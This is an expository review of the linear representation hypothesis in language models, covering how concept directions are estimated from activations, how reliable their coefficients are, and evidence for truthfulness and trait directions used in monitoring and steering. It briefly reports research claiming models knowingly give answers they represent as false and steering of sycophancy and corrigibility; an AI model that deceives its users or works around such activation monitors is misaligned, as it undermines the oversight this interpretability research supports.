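# Linear directions for high-level concepts in language models, and how reliably their coefficients can be estimated

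## Activations, concept directions and coefficients

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. As it runs, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that encode the text so far. Many methods for monitoring and editing these models treat a concept such as harmfulness, helpfulness or truthfulness as a direction in the space of activations. Under that assumption, the amount of harmfulness in a passage is a single number, called the concept's coefficient. Monitoring methods compute this number, and editing methods change it. Both need an estimate of the direction, which researchers compute from example texts, often a few hundred. Researchers disagree about how good these estimates are and whether every concept has a single direction.

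A model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector. Each layer in turn then revises these vectors, mixing in information from other tokens. The activation h is the vector for one token at one layer, and it has d entries. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) uses Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model with 32 layers and a d of 4,096. A single entry rarely has a meaning that anyone can name, but researchers hope that certain weighted combinations of entries do.

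### An activation as a sum of concepts

Adila, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment, Simplified*, state the assumption in its plainest form. They suppose that the space contains concept directions z₁, z₂, …, zₖ, each a vector of length 1 and each perpendicular to all the others, and that any activation is a weighted sum of them:

h = α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + … + αₖzₖ

The coefficient αᵢ is the amount of concept i in the activation. Each concept is harmful, helpful or neutral, and an edit is meant to lower the coefficients of harmful concepts and raise those of helpful ones. *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (2023), by the same group, used this decomposition a year earlier for models that match images to written descriptions.

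We can recover a coefficient from h with a dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The dot product of two perpendicular vectors is 0, and that of a length-1 vector with itself is 1. So when the concept directions are perpendicular and have length 1, only the first term of h contributes to h · z₁, and the result is α₁. Dividing a dot product by the lengths of both vectors gives their cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle φ between them. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors in opposite directions.

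As a three-dimensional example, let z₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) stand for harmfulness, z₂ = (−0.8, 0.6, 0) for formality and z₃ = (0, 0, 1) for text length. An activation with coefficients 2, 1 and 3 is then h = (0.4, 2.2, 3). We can recover the harmfulness coefficient from h and z₁ alone by taking their dot product, 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 2.2 + 0 × 3 = 2. The cosine similarity between h and z₁ is about 0.53, but it can't replace the coefficient because it also depends on the other parts of h. If the text-length coefficient dropped to zero, the harmfulness coefficient would still be 2, but the cosine similarity would rise to about 0.89.

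Steering adds a multiple λ of a direction to the activation while the model runs. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to compute a vector for a chosen concept and add it at chosen layers during generation. With λ = 3, the example activation becomes h + 3z₁ = (2.2, 4.6, 3). This raises the harmfulness coefficient to 5 and leaves the other two at 1 and 3.

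Projection removal instead subtracts the activation's component along the direction. In this example, the result is h − 2z₁ = (−0.8, 0.6, 3), whose dot product with z₁ is 0. For a vector θ that does not have length 1, the formula is h − ((h · θ) / (θ · θ)) θ. Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, whereas the size of a removal depends on the input. Adila and colleagues also add the component instead of subtracting it to boost a helpful concept, which doubles the concept's coefficient if the direction is exactly right.

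This arithmetic works only if the directions are perpendicular, and a space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. Storing more concepts than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it forces some directions to overlap. Suppose a fourth concept lies at 60 degrees to z₁, a cosine of 0.5, and has a coefficient of 2 in the text. The dot product with z₁ is then 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 instead of 2, which is 50% too high even though the direction z₁ is exactly right.

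### Four ways to estimate a direction

Researchers cannot read the true concepts z directly from a model, so they estimate a direction θ, which is a mixture of those concepts: θ = γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + … + γₖzₖ. In a perfect estimate, every γ is zero except the one for the intended concept.

Researchers usually estimate a concept direction from contrastive pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ in the concept and as little as possible otherwise. In Braun's dataset for short-sightedness, for example, a question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. One copy of the text ends with the impatient answer and the other with the patient one. Braun records the activation at the answer token in layer 13 and uses 250 such samples for each vector.

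The simplest estimator is the difference of means, which is the average activation for texts that have the concept minus the average for texts that lack it. As the amount of data grows, the result converges to a fixed vector, δ. This vector points along z only if everything else in the texts averages out to the same value in both groups. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) turns this into a statistical model in which the pair differences, after a change of coordinates and rescaling to length 1, scatter around one concept direction.

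Subtracting a second mean is meant to remove an offset that all of a model's activations share. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) write an activation as the sum of three parts: a multiple of the wanted direction, a noise vector that differs from text to text, and this constant offset. Averaging over more texts shrinks the noise but not the offset. They averaged activations from fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, and listed the vocabulary items closest to each average. The five closest items were the same for all three genres, beginning with "unthinkable" and "enormous". After they subtracted the mean over general training text, the fantasy list began with "enchanted", "mystical" and "magical".

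Logistic regression fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that w · h + b, converted to a probability, predicts as well as possible whether the concept is present in the text with activation h. The result is a linear probe, and researchers often take w as the estimated direction. The method assumes that the log-odds of the concept change linearly with the activation. When activations have thousands of entries and there are only a few hundred examples, many weight vectors separate the training texts perfectly, so the method also needs a rule for choosing among them.

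Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) corrects the difference of means for the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each entry varies and how strongly each pair of entries varies together within a class. Its direction is Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), where μ₊ and μ₋ are the two class means, and it assumes both classes have the same covariance. If the entries varied equally and independently, the correction would not change the direction, which is why *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) treats the difference of means as a special case of LDA.

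An example with two entries shows what the correction does. Suppose a concept raises the first entry by 1 and leaves the second alone, while unrelated noise has variance 1 in each entry and a correlation of 0.8 between them. The difference of means is (1, 0). LDA gives a multiple of (1, −0.8), which is 39 degrees away from the difference of means. Subtracting 0.8 times the second entry cancels much of the noise in the first, so the standard deviation of the noise in the reading falls from 1 to 0.6. The concept still raises the reading by 1, which makes the LDA direction a clearly better detector. But steering with it also shifts the second entry, which the concept doesn't affect.

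*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a concept's pattern and its filter. The pattern is the direction along which activations move when the concept changes, and the filter is the direction from which a classifier best predicts the concept. Haufe and colleagues introduced this distinction in brain imaging. The difference of means estimates the pattern if the concept varies independently of everything else in the data, while LDA and linear probes estimate the filter. Fel and colleagues show that projecting out the pattern leaves no linearly readable trace of the concept, while projecting out the filter leaves a remainder that another linear classifier can detect. In the two-entry case, projecting out the filter (1, −0.8) only reduces the distance between the class means from 1 to 0.62.

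Multiplying a classifier's weights (the filter) by the covariance of the activations, Σ, converts them into a pattern. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) also takes this conversion from Haufe and colleagues. In this example, Σ times (1, −0.8) is (0.36, 0), which points along the difference of means.

Singular value decomposition takes the pair differences as rows of a table and finds the direction along which the sum of their squared components is largest. Adila and colleagues apply it to differences between helpful and harmful answers that the model itself has written, and they keep several of the resulting directions instead of one. The method relies on the concept accounting for more of the differences than anything else does. The mean can still recover the concept when this isn't true. For example, if two pairs both differ by 1 in the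 concept, and by +3 and −3 in text length, the mean of the differences is (1, 0), which is the concept direction, but the top singular direction is (0, 1), which is text length. Singular value decomposition also doesn't determine the sign of the direction, so someone has to check which end means "more" of the concept.

### What "reliable" can mean

A paper may call a direction reliable in any of three senses. The direction may be stable, meaning that a new sample of texts would give nearly the same vector. It may represent the intended concept rather than something that tends to occur with it in the data. Or its coefficients may be accurate, meaning that the coefficient for a new input is close to the true one.

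The stability of θ depends on its variance, which is how much θ would scatter around its average if it were computed repeatedly from new sets of pairs. Variance shrinks as the sets get larger. Whether θ is on target depends on its bias, the gap between that average and z, which more data of the same kind do not shrink. In Jorgensen and colleagues' model, the shared offset causes only bias, and the text-to-text noise causes only variance.

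Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, measured stability on its own. They collected pairs of messages, one pleased and one annoyed, on shared topics in English, Hausa and Yoruba. They repeatedly divided fifteen topics into two groups, computed a difference-of-means vector from each group, and took the cosine similarity of the two vectors. Across four models, the average cosine was between 0.737 and 0.870 for English and between 0.101 and 0.399 for Yoruba. In Gemma 4 E2B, the model with the 0.101 average, a linear probe at the same layer still classified 62.5% of new Yoruba messages correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Above-chance classification, though modest here, therefore doesn't prove that the direction is reproducible.

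The opposite failure occurred in the same study. For Yoruba in a model called AfroLlama, averaging over all tokens gave a sentiment direction with a split-half agreement of 0.943. That direction had a cosine of 0.997, ignoring sign, with the direction that separates long texts from short ones. Judged on stability alone, it would have been the better estimate by a wide margin, but it measured almost nothing but length. Said and colleagues caught this because they had set a limit on the overlap with length beforehand, though such a check works only for correlates that researchers have thought of.

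The estimators also differ in variance. At d = 4,096, a difference of means requires estimating 4,096 numbers, while the covariance in LDA has about 8.4 million distinct entries, so correcting for noise means estimating far more from the same texts. Logistic regression doesn't compute the covariance explicitly, but its weights still depend on it. In Said and colleagues' data, mean differences agreed across halves better than probe weights did in all 23 comparisons. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports a similar gap. Each probe there had five versions, each trained with a different fifth of the data left out, and the median cosine between the two least similar versions was 0.82 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.84 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The same measure was 0.99 for the difference of means, and also for the probe weights once they were multiplied by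 the covariance. These figures overstate every method's stability, because any two of the five training sets share about three quarters of their examples, whereas Said and colleagues compared groups with no topic in common.

Braun divides the sources of error slightly differently, into estimation error, which comes from fitting to limited data, and approximation error, which comes from the form of the edit. Approximation error occurs when even the best vector of that form cannot match how the model represents the behaviour. Adding one fixed vector is about the simplest form of edit, so it keeps estimation error low but may leave approximation error high. Better-matched pairs can reduce a bias towards sentence length, but they cannot help if the concept has no single direction.

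Accurate readings are the hardest of the three to get. A reading needs a zero point and a unit. Braun sets zero halfway between the two class means and puts the means at −1 and +1, so a reading of 1 corresponds to a typical positive example. This fixes the scale but doesn't remove the errors caused by a tilted direction. In the three-dimensional example, if the estimate is θ = 0.8z₁ + 0.6z₃, it has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with true harmfulness and is tilted towards text length. For the activation with coefficients 2, 1 and 3, the reading is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.4. For equally harmful texts with length coefficients of 0 and −3, the readings are 1.6 and −0.2. The true value is 2 in all three cases. The tilt of θ is fixed, but the error it causes changes from one input to the next, so subtracting a constant will not correct it.

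## What the linear hypothesis claims and why it might hold

The calculations so far assume that a concept has a direction z to estimate, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis. The strongest version is that training gives every high-level concept its own direction in a model's activations, and that the coefficient along this direction both measures and controls how much of the concept the model expresses. Concepts that can vary independently would have perpendicular directions. If this were true, reading and steering would work as cleanly in a real model as in the earlier three-dimensional example. Victor Veitch, a statistician who has worked on making the hypothesis precise, calls it "widely believed folk wisdom" in his talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*. He says he soon stopped trying to decide whether it was true and began working out what it meant.

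### From word analogies to language models

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) begins the modern history in 2013 with Mikolov and colleagues, who studied the word vectors of an early kind of neural language model. They found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". If that held exactly for all such pairs, adding one fixed vector to any male word would give its female counterpart. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues used the same regularity to edit word vectors, an early case of projection removal. They computed a gender direction from pairs such as "she" and "he" and removed the component along it from the vectors of words that should be gender-neutral, such as the names of occupations.

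The regularity was less consistent than the famous examples suggest. Lee and colleagues cite results for GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, which solved 75% of the questions in one analogy test but fewer than 30% in a larger one called BATS.

Elhage and colleagues popularised the present form of the hypothesis in 2022, when they proposed that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues counted 2 new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" that year and 447 in 2025. Nanda and colleagues ran an early test in 2023 on a small model trained on move lists from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The board was linearly readable,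 and the first probes did poorly because the researchers had chosen the wrong concept.

### Two directions for one concept

Researchers have used "linear" in three senses. Some meant that word pairs such as king–queen and man–woman differ by parallel vectors, others that a linear probe can measure the concept, and others that adding a vector can change it. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) defines these senses and uses the definitions to prove how they are related.

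This account concerns the last step of the model's computation. The final layer produces an activation h for the context. For each word y in its vocabulary, the model also stores a fixed vector u(y), called the word's unembedding. The probability that y comes next is proportional to exp(h · u(y)).

A concept, in this account, is anything about the output that can change in isolation, such as male→female. The arrow fixes which end counts as "more". A counterfactual pair is two words that differ only in that concept, like "king" and "queen". The concept has an output direction z_out if u(queen) − u(king), u(woman) − u(man) and all the other differences are positive multiples of one vector. The link to probing then takes one line:

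log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · u(queen) − h · u(king) = a (h · z_out)

The positive number a depends on the word pair, but the direction is the same for every pair. The log-odds of the concept therefore change linearly with h, as logistic regression assumes. A probe trained on ordinary text can still differ from z_out. For example, if French texts were mostly about men, the probe could treat French as a sign that the text is about a man, but z_out would avoid this error because it comes from matched words.

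Steering changes h, so it needs a direction in the space of contexts. Park and colleagues consider pairs of contexts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". These contexts give different probabilities for male→female but agree on every concept that is causally separable from it, meaning that the values of the two concepts can be combined freely. Male→female and English→French are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" fill all four combinations. English→French and English→Russian are not causally separable because a word can't be changed from English to both French and Russian at once. If the differences between all such pairs of contexts point the same way, that shared direction is the concept's input direction, z_in. Its dot product with the concept's z_out is positive, and its dot product with the z_out of every causally separable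 concept is zero. Adding λz_in to h therefore makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" without favouring "roi" over "king".

A vocabulary of four words shows why the input and output directions for a concept can differ. Let u(king) = (0, 0), u(queen) = (1, 0), u(roi) = (1, 1) and u(reine) = (2, 1). The output direction is (1, 0) for male→female and (1, 1) for English→French. Adding (1, 0) to h raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 1, but it raises those of "roi" over "king" by 1 too, so French also becomes more likely. Adding (1, −1) instead raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by the same amount and leaves those of "roi" over "king" unchanged, so (1, −1) is the input direction for male→female. In the terms used earlier, the output direction is a filter and the input direction is a pattern.

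### Why perpendicularity depends on the inner product

In this example the two output directions are 45 degrees apart even though gender and language are causally separable, but that angle has no significance. Suppose we replace every word vector (p, q) with (p − q, q) and every activation (p, q) with (p, p + q). All the dot products between activations and word vectors stay the same, and so do the model's predictions. But the output directions are now (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are perpendicular, and the input direction for male→female has become (1, 0), the same as its output direction. The training objective depends on these vectors only through the predicted probabilities, so it does not favor 90 degrees over 45. Any other invertible change of coordinates for the word vectors also leaves the predictions unchanged, provided that the activations undergo the matching inverse change.

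An inner product, such as the ordinary dot product, is a rule for multiplying two vectors that defines lengths and angles. Park and colleagues choose one that makes causally separable concepts perpendicular, and call it a causal inner product. They write it as v · Mw, where M is a matrix, and prove that multiplying z_out by M gives z_in. This is useful because matched word pairs are much easier to collect than pairs of contexts that differ in exactly one concept.

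To find M, they assume that one concept's value for a random word in the vocabulary is uncorrelated with the value of any causally separable concept. For example, knowing that a word is French tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption applies to the word list, not to running text, where such correlations are common. It narrows M to a family of matrices, from which they choose the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors. In the four-word vocabulary, this inverse has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). Multiplying (1, 0) by it gives (4, −4), which points along the correct steering direction. Whitening changes coordinates so that this inner product becomes the ordinary dot product. In the new coordinates, the word vectors have the same variance in every direction and their entries are uncorrelated.

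Park and colleagues tested the hypothesis on Llama 2 7B with 27 concepts, each defined by between 4 and 63 word pairs. They left out one pair at a time, computed the direction from the rest, and projected the missing pair's difference onto it. For 26 concepts, the left-out pairs lined up with the direction much better than random word pairs did. The exception was thing→part, with pairs such as "bus" and "seats". The French→Spanish direction, computed from words alone, separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, but the male→female direction did not. To test steering, they added growing multiples of the male→female input direction to the model's representation after the prompt "Long live the". The word "queen" became the most likely continuation, and "king" dropped out of the top five. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", the same edit made "woman" the most likely continuation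 and "queen" the second most likely.

These results are good, but the concepts are mostly grammar and vocabulary. Each word in a pair must be a single token, which rules out even "princess" because Llama 2 splits it in two. It is hard to see which word pairs would define harmfulness or sycophancy. The theory also covers only the final layer, while most steering, including Braun's, is done in the middle layers. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) examines intermediate layers and names of several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth" in the class of baseball players.

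### Whether the perpendicularity means anything

Under the causal inner product, most of the 27 directions were nearly perpendicular to each other. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended the method to concepts without a natural opposite, such as being an animal. They also reported a pattern in hierarchies. For example, the difference between the mammal vector and the animal vector is perpendicular to the animal vector.

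Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that random data give similar results. They reran the original code on new word lists. Words for joy scattered around zero on the axis for sadness, although one would expect opposites to have negative values. They also made up five categories of unrelated words, one beginning with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and these categories were perpendicular in the same way as the animal categories. The pattern remained even when they replaced the model's trained word vectors with random ones.

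Golechha and colleagues trace this to whitening and the number of dimensions. If a model had at least as many dimensions as words, whitening could make all the word vectors perpendicular, whatever the words meant, and any invented hierarchy would pass the test. Real vocabularies have more words than the model has dimensions. But in d dimensions, the cosine between two random vectors averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is about 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2 7B. We would therefore expect a cosine near zero between two concepts even if their vectors were unrelated.

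Lee and colleagues report a reply from Park and colleagues, who compared their hierarchies with a random control. The mammal vector m minus the animal vector is perpendicular to the animal vector, but if a random vector r replaces the animal vector, m − r is far from perpendicular to r. Lee and colleagues consider this contrast nearly trivial. Since m · r is close to zero, (m − r) · r is close to −r · r, which is nonzero for any nonzero vector. The invented categories seem a fairer control to methodologists and sceptics, because their vectors come from the words they contain, just as the animal vector comes partly from mammal words. Those categories also pass the test, so the reply does not successfully defend the perpendicularity results.

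The objection mainly weakens the 2024 paper's evidence from angles between concepts. High dimensions make unrelated vectors nearly perpendicular, but they don't explain why the difference between a left-out pair of words lines up with the differences between other pairs, or why adding a vector turns "king" into "queen". Park and colleagues had found that ordinary angles separated most concepts in Llama 2 but failed in Gemma 2B, a Google model, where the causal inner product succeeded. Whitening would tend to produce that success with any vectors. They also found that some groups of related concepts, such as verb forms, were not perpendicular. Part of that grouping may come from shared words. If the vectors for "accept", "accepts" and "accepted" were perpendicular and equally long, the differences accepts − accept and accepted − accept would still have a cosine of 0.5.

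Some independent evidence suggests that whitening is useful. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes a sparse autoencoder trained on a model's word vectors. This kind of network learns a set of directions and represents each vector using only a few of them. Without whitening, the learned directions had no coherent meaning. This supports whitening as a preprocessing step, but it doesn't show that the resulting angles reflect which concepts can vary freely.

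### Why training might produce directions

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* that next-token prediction favours representing concepts as directions. They assume a simplified world in which language depends on hidden yes-or-no concepts, and each word corresponds to exactly one combination of them. A context fixes some of the concepts and leaves the rest open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender. The probabilities of the next words depend only on the fixed concepts. The model consists only of a freely adjustable vector for each kind of context and each word, with no layers, and its probabilities are proportional to exp(h · u(y)) as before.

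Their simpler argument uses contexts that leave gender open. It assumes that the log-odds of female over male are the same in all these contexts and for every word pair. For king and queen, the log-odds equal h · (u(queen) − u(king)), where h is the context vector. The king–queen and man–woman differences must therefore have the same dot product with each of these context vectors, so they can differ only in directions orthogonal to all of them. The assumption holds if the concepts are statistically independent, but in real text the odds of "she" over "he" vary with the topic. Jiang and colleagues accept that the assumption is restrictive.

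Their main argument uses contexts that do fix gender. Let h₁ be the vector for contexts that require a female word, h₀ the vector for contexts that require a male one, and v the difference u(queen) − u(king). After a female context, the correct probability of "king" is zero. The model can approach zero but never reach it, so training keeps pushing h₁ · v up and h₀ · v down. Jiang and colleagues write the loss for this part of the task as

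exp(−h₁ · v) + exp(h₀ · v)

This is also the loss for a linear classifier with weights v that has to separate h₁ from h₀. Many directions of v would separate the two, and the loss approaches zero along any of them. But Soudry and colleagues showed in 2018 that gradient descent, the standard training procedure of repeated small steps that reduce the loss, converges to the direction that separates the two classes by the widest margin. A preference that comes from the training procedure and not from the loss is called an implicit bias. The widest-margin direction depends on h₁ and h₀ but not on the word pair, so man–woman, actor–actress and king–queen all converge to the same direction.

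We can see this with h₁ = (1, 1) and h₀ = (−1, 1). If a word pair's difference is v = (v₁, v₂), the loss is exp(−v₁) × (exp(v₂) + exp(−v₂)). The loss keeps falling as v₁ grows, and for any given v₁ it is lowest at v₂ = 0. Training therefore turns v towards the direction (1, 0), wherever it starts.

So far the context vectors have stayed fixed. Jiang and colleagues prove that if these vectors are also trained, and all the vectors start perpendicular and equally long, then v also aligns with h₁ − h₀. The input and output directions then match under the ordinary dot product, without whitening. If the directions match and the model has learned the probabilities correctly, concepts that have no connection in the hidden world also end up with perpendicular directions. This could explain why ordinary angles worked fairly well in Llama 2.

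In simulations with three to seven concepts and random dependencies between them, the average cosine between word differences for the same concept was at least 0.97. The cosine between word and context differences was about as high. But when every training context fixed the same two concepts together, the direction for one concept depended on the value of the other. A wider range of contexts removed this dependence. In Llama 2, Jiang and colleagues compared translations of the same sentences from books. The French–Spanish difference between contexts was closer to the French–Spanish difference between words than to unrelated concepts, but the cosines were much lower than in the simulations.

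The proof covers only the part of the training task in which each context fixes a single concept, and it describes where the directions end up after unlimited training. I therefore take it as a plausible mechanism, not as a prediction that any given concept will be linear. Lee and colleagues also point out that the argument concerns the final layer, while experiments usually find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, a difference no one has fully explained.

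The statistics of the training text may also explain why concepts have linear directions. Merullo and colleagues, cited by Lee and colleagues, found that a linear map could take a model from a country to its capital, a pair of words that often occur together. This failed for relations whose words rarely occur together, such as companies and their chief executives. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives the geometry of hierarchies from how often words appear near one another. On this account, the broad branches of a taxonomy separate along the directions of greatest variation and finer branches along directions of less variation, and the pattern carries over to large language models. The explanation doesn't require concept directions to be exactly perpendicular, so the hierarchy could be real even though the perpendicularity test cannot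 establish it.

### How much of the hypothesis steering needs

Lee and colleagues adopt Smith's (2024) distinction between a strong form of the hypothesis, that all the concepts a network uses are directions, and a weak form, that some are. The strong form is false, since researchers have found concepts with other shapes, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. A softer version, that nearly all concepts are approximately linear, remains open but is hard to test without a list of the concepts a model uses. The weak form is almost certainly true, given examples like male→female, but no counterexample could refute it, because it allows for concepts that aren't directions.

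Steering requires the weak form to hold for the particular concept being steered, at the layer and on the kinds of text where the edit will apply. The concept only has to be approximately linear over the range of λ in use. Knowing that gender is linear isn't enough to justify steering towards honesty, because it tells us nothing about honesty. The strong form isn't needed, since whether the days of the week form a circle doesn't matter for steering towards honesty. Adila and colleagues' decomposition into perpendicular concepts requires much more, as does any guarantee that an edit will leave every other concept unchanged.

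Lee and colleagues propose stating each claim for a named model, layer, concept and set of inputs, with a tolerance for error. They also distinguish two meanings of such a claim. The first is that a linear function of the activation predicts the concept to within the tolerance, which a probe can test. The second is that the model uses this representation, so that changing it changes the output as a change in the concept would. Prediction alone can be enough for monitoring, but steering also requires the model to use the direction, which an accurate probe can't establish.

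## The evidence for directions of truthfulness, harmfulness and character traits

The best-tested directions so far are for gender, language and grammar. For concepts that matter more to a model's behaviour, such as truthfulness or harmfulness, three kinds of experiment provide evidence of different strengths. In a decoding experiment, researchers train a linear probe and test it on new texts of the same kind. High accuracy means that the activations carry information about the concept, or about something correlated with it in the data. In an intervention, researchers add or remove the direction while the model runs and check whether the output changes as expected. In a transfer experiment, they estimate the direction on one kind of text and use it on a very different kind, ideally one where a suspected correlate has the opposite relationship to the concept. Researchers can test transfer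 for both probes and interventions, and the two results often differ.

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of intervention. Adding or suppressing a direction tests whether it can affect the output. Removing the direction and measuring the loss in performance tests whether it is necessary for that performance. Removing the concept completely and then restoring only the direction tests whether it is sufficient. Nearly all the interventions below add or suppress a direction, so they show that it influences the output, but not that it is necessary or sufficient.

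### Truthfulness

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) looked for truthfulness in LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta. Their data came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They trained a linear probe on the output of each attention head, a component that carries information between tokens within a layer. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best classified 83.3% of held-out answers correctly.

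To steer the model, they shifted the output of each head with the most accurate probes along that head's truthful direction. The benchmark's main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't do well by replying "I have no comment" to everything. Steering raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1% in Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions.

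On the original LLaMA 7B, the score was 30.5% without steering. With each direction at its own best strength, it was 31.2% for random directions, 34.8% for the probe weights and 42.3% for the difference of means. An arbitrary push therefore doesn't explain the gain. The difference of means also beat the probe weights, as we would expect if a pattern is better for steering and a filter is better for classification. But the same edit had a much smaller effect on multiple-choice questions, where the share in which the model gave the true answer the highest probability rose from 25.7% to 28.8%.

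Steering with directions and settings from TruthfulQA also modestly improved LLaMA 7B's accuracy on other benchmarks. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on questions that people had typed into Google, from 89.6% to 91.1% on trivia questions, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark. Stronger steering also made the model answer "I have no comment" more often. This would be expected if the direction partly represented caution, which helps on TruthfulQA's many trick questions.

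Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, designed their data to separate truth from such correlates. They wrote simple statements from templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]", "The Spanish word '[word]' means '[English word]'" and "x is larger than y", along with negated versions. A probe for truth might only detect probable text. In the Spanish statements, truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95 in the largest model. In the negated Spanish statements the correlation was −0.89, because adding "not" often leaves the most probable next word unchanged. For example, "France" is still the most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in".

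They first located the relevant activations in Llama 2 13B using two prompts, one ending with the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and the other with the true statement that Toronto is in Canada. They replaced one activation at a time in the false prompt with its counterpart from the true one, and measured how far the model's output moved towards "TRUE". The activations that mattered were at the city name, the final position and the end of the statement, including its full stop. They therefore trained their probes on activations at the end of the statement.

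In some layers of the 13B model, the direction separating true from false city statements was nearly perpendicular to the one for negated city statements. Marks and Tegmark explain this with a second feature, such as a close association between two words. Suppose the truth coefficient is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the association coefficient is 1 for matching pairs like Paris and France and −1 for mismatched pairs. True ordinary statements have matching pairs, so the true mean minus the false mean is 2 for truth and 2 for association. True negated statements have mismatched pairs, so the difference is 2 for truth and −2 for association. The vectors (2, 2) and (2, −2) are perpendicular, although the truth direction is the same in both datasets. Their average is (2, 0), which has only a truth component.

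This suggests that probes should be trained on statements together with their opposites, and doing so improved transfer. In the 13B and 70B models, every type of probe trained on both "larger than" and "smaller than" number comparisons classified more than 95% of the Spanish statements correctly. Probes trained to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance on datasets where probability and truth conflict. This is strong evidence that the larger models linearly encode something closer to truth than to plausibility. The effect depends on model size. True and false statements in the "larger than" and "smaller than" datasets separated along opposite directions in the 13B model, and along a shared direction only in the 70B model.

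Marks and Tegmark then added each probe's direction to the activations of false Spanish statements and asked the model to label them. They report the fraction of the gap between false and true statements that the edit closed, where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as true ones. In the 13B model, the difference-of-means direction from city statements and their negations closed 0.85 of the gap, while the logistic-regression direction closed 0.33. The two probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so this difference could not be predicted from their decoding accuracy.

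In a control that weakens the result, the direction that separates probable from improbable text closed 0.70 of the gap in the 13B model, even though it came from text that makes no factual claims. Marks and Tegmark note that truth and probability nearly coincide in the Spanish statements, which may explain this. They ran the interventions only on those statements, so the interventions can't separate truth from probability the way the probes did. All the statements were also uncontroversial, so the experiments can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed".

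Zou and colleagues partly addressed that gap by testing on TruthfulQA, which consists of questions on which common belief is wrong. They gave Llama 2 Chat models a question and an answer, asked for the amount of truthfulness, and recorded the activation at the prompt's last token. Their direction was the top singular direction of differences between such activations. To answer a TruthfulQA question, they picked the option with the highest reading along this direction. Averaged over the 7B, 13B and 70B models, this method chose the right answer 56.8% to 60.7% of the time, depending on which examples they used to find the direction. Choosing the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability was right 32.3% of the time. One set of examples came from school science questions, so the direction transferred to a quite different kind of question.

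Zou and colleagues conclude that the models often knowingly give answers they represent as false, which the researchers call dishonesty, but a simpler baseline makes this interpretation less convincing. When the researchers asked the models how truthful each answer was, accuracy averaged 47.2%. In the 13B model it was 50.3%, about the same as the 49.6% to 54.2% from the direction. The low standard score may therefore largely reflect the scoring rule, since the most probable continuation of a question about a popular myth is often the myth. The direction still did better than asking in the 7B and 70B models, by at least 6 percentage points.

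Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that language models represent truth because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model that can tell which kind of text it is reading will predict the next statement better. They trained a one-layer model on data with this property. It memorised individual facts within a few steps, then learned over a longer period to separate true from false statements linearly, which lowered its prediction loss. They also found supporting evidence in pretrained language models. On this account, the direction is useful because it predicts how reliable the rest of the text will be. A statement's truth usually matches the reliability of its source, but not when a liar says something true.

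### Character traits and other behaviours

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, extended steering to seven behaviours, including corrigibility (here, accepting changes from developers) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The two prompts in each contrastive pair had the same multiple-choice question but different answer letters. The steering vector was the difference in mean activations at the answer letter, and they added it at every token after the user's prompt.

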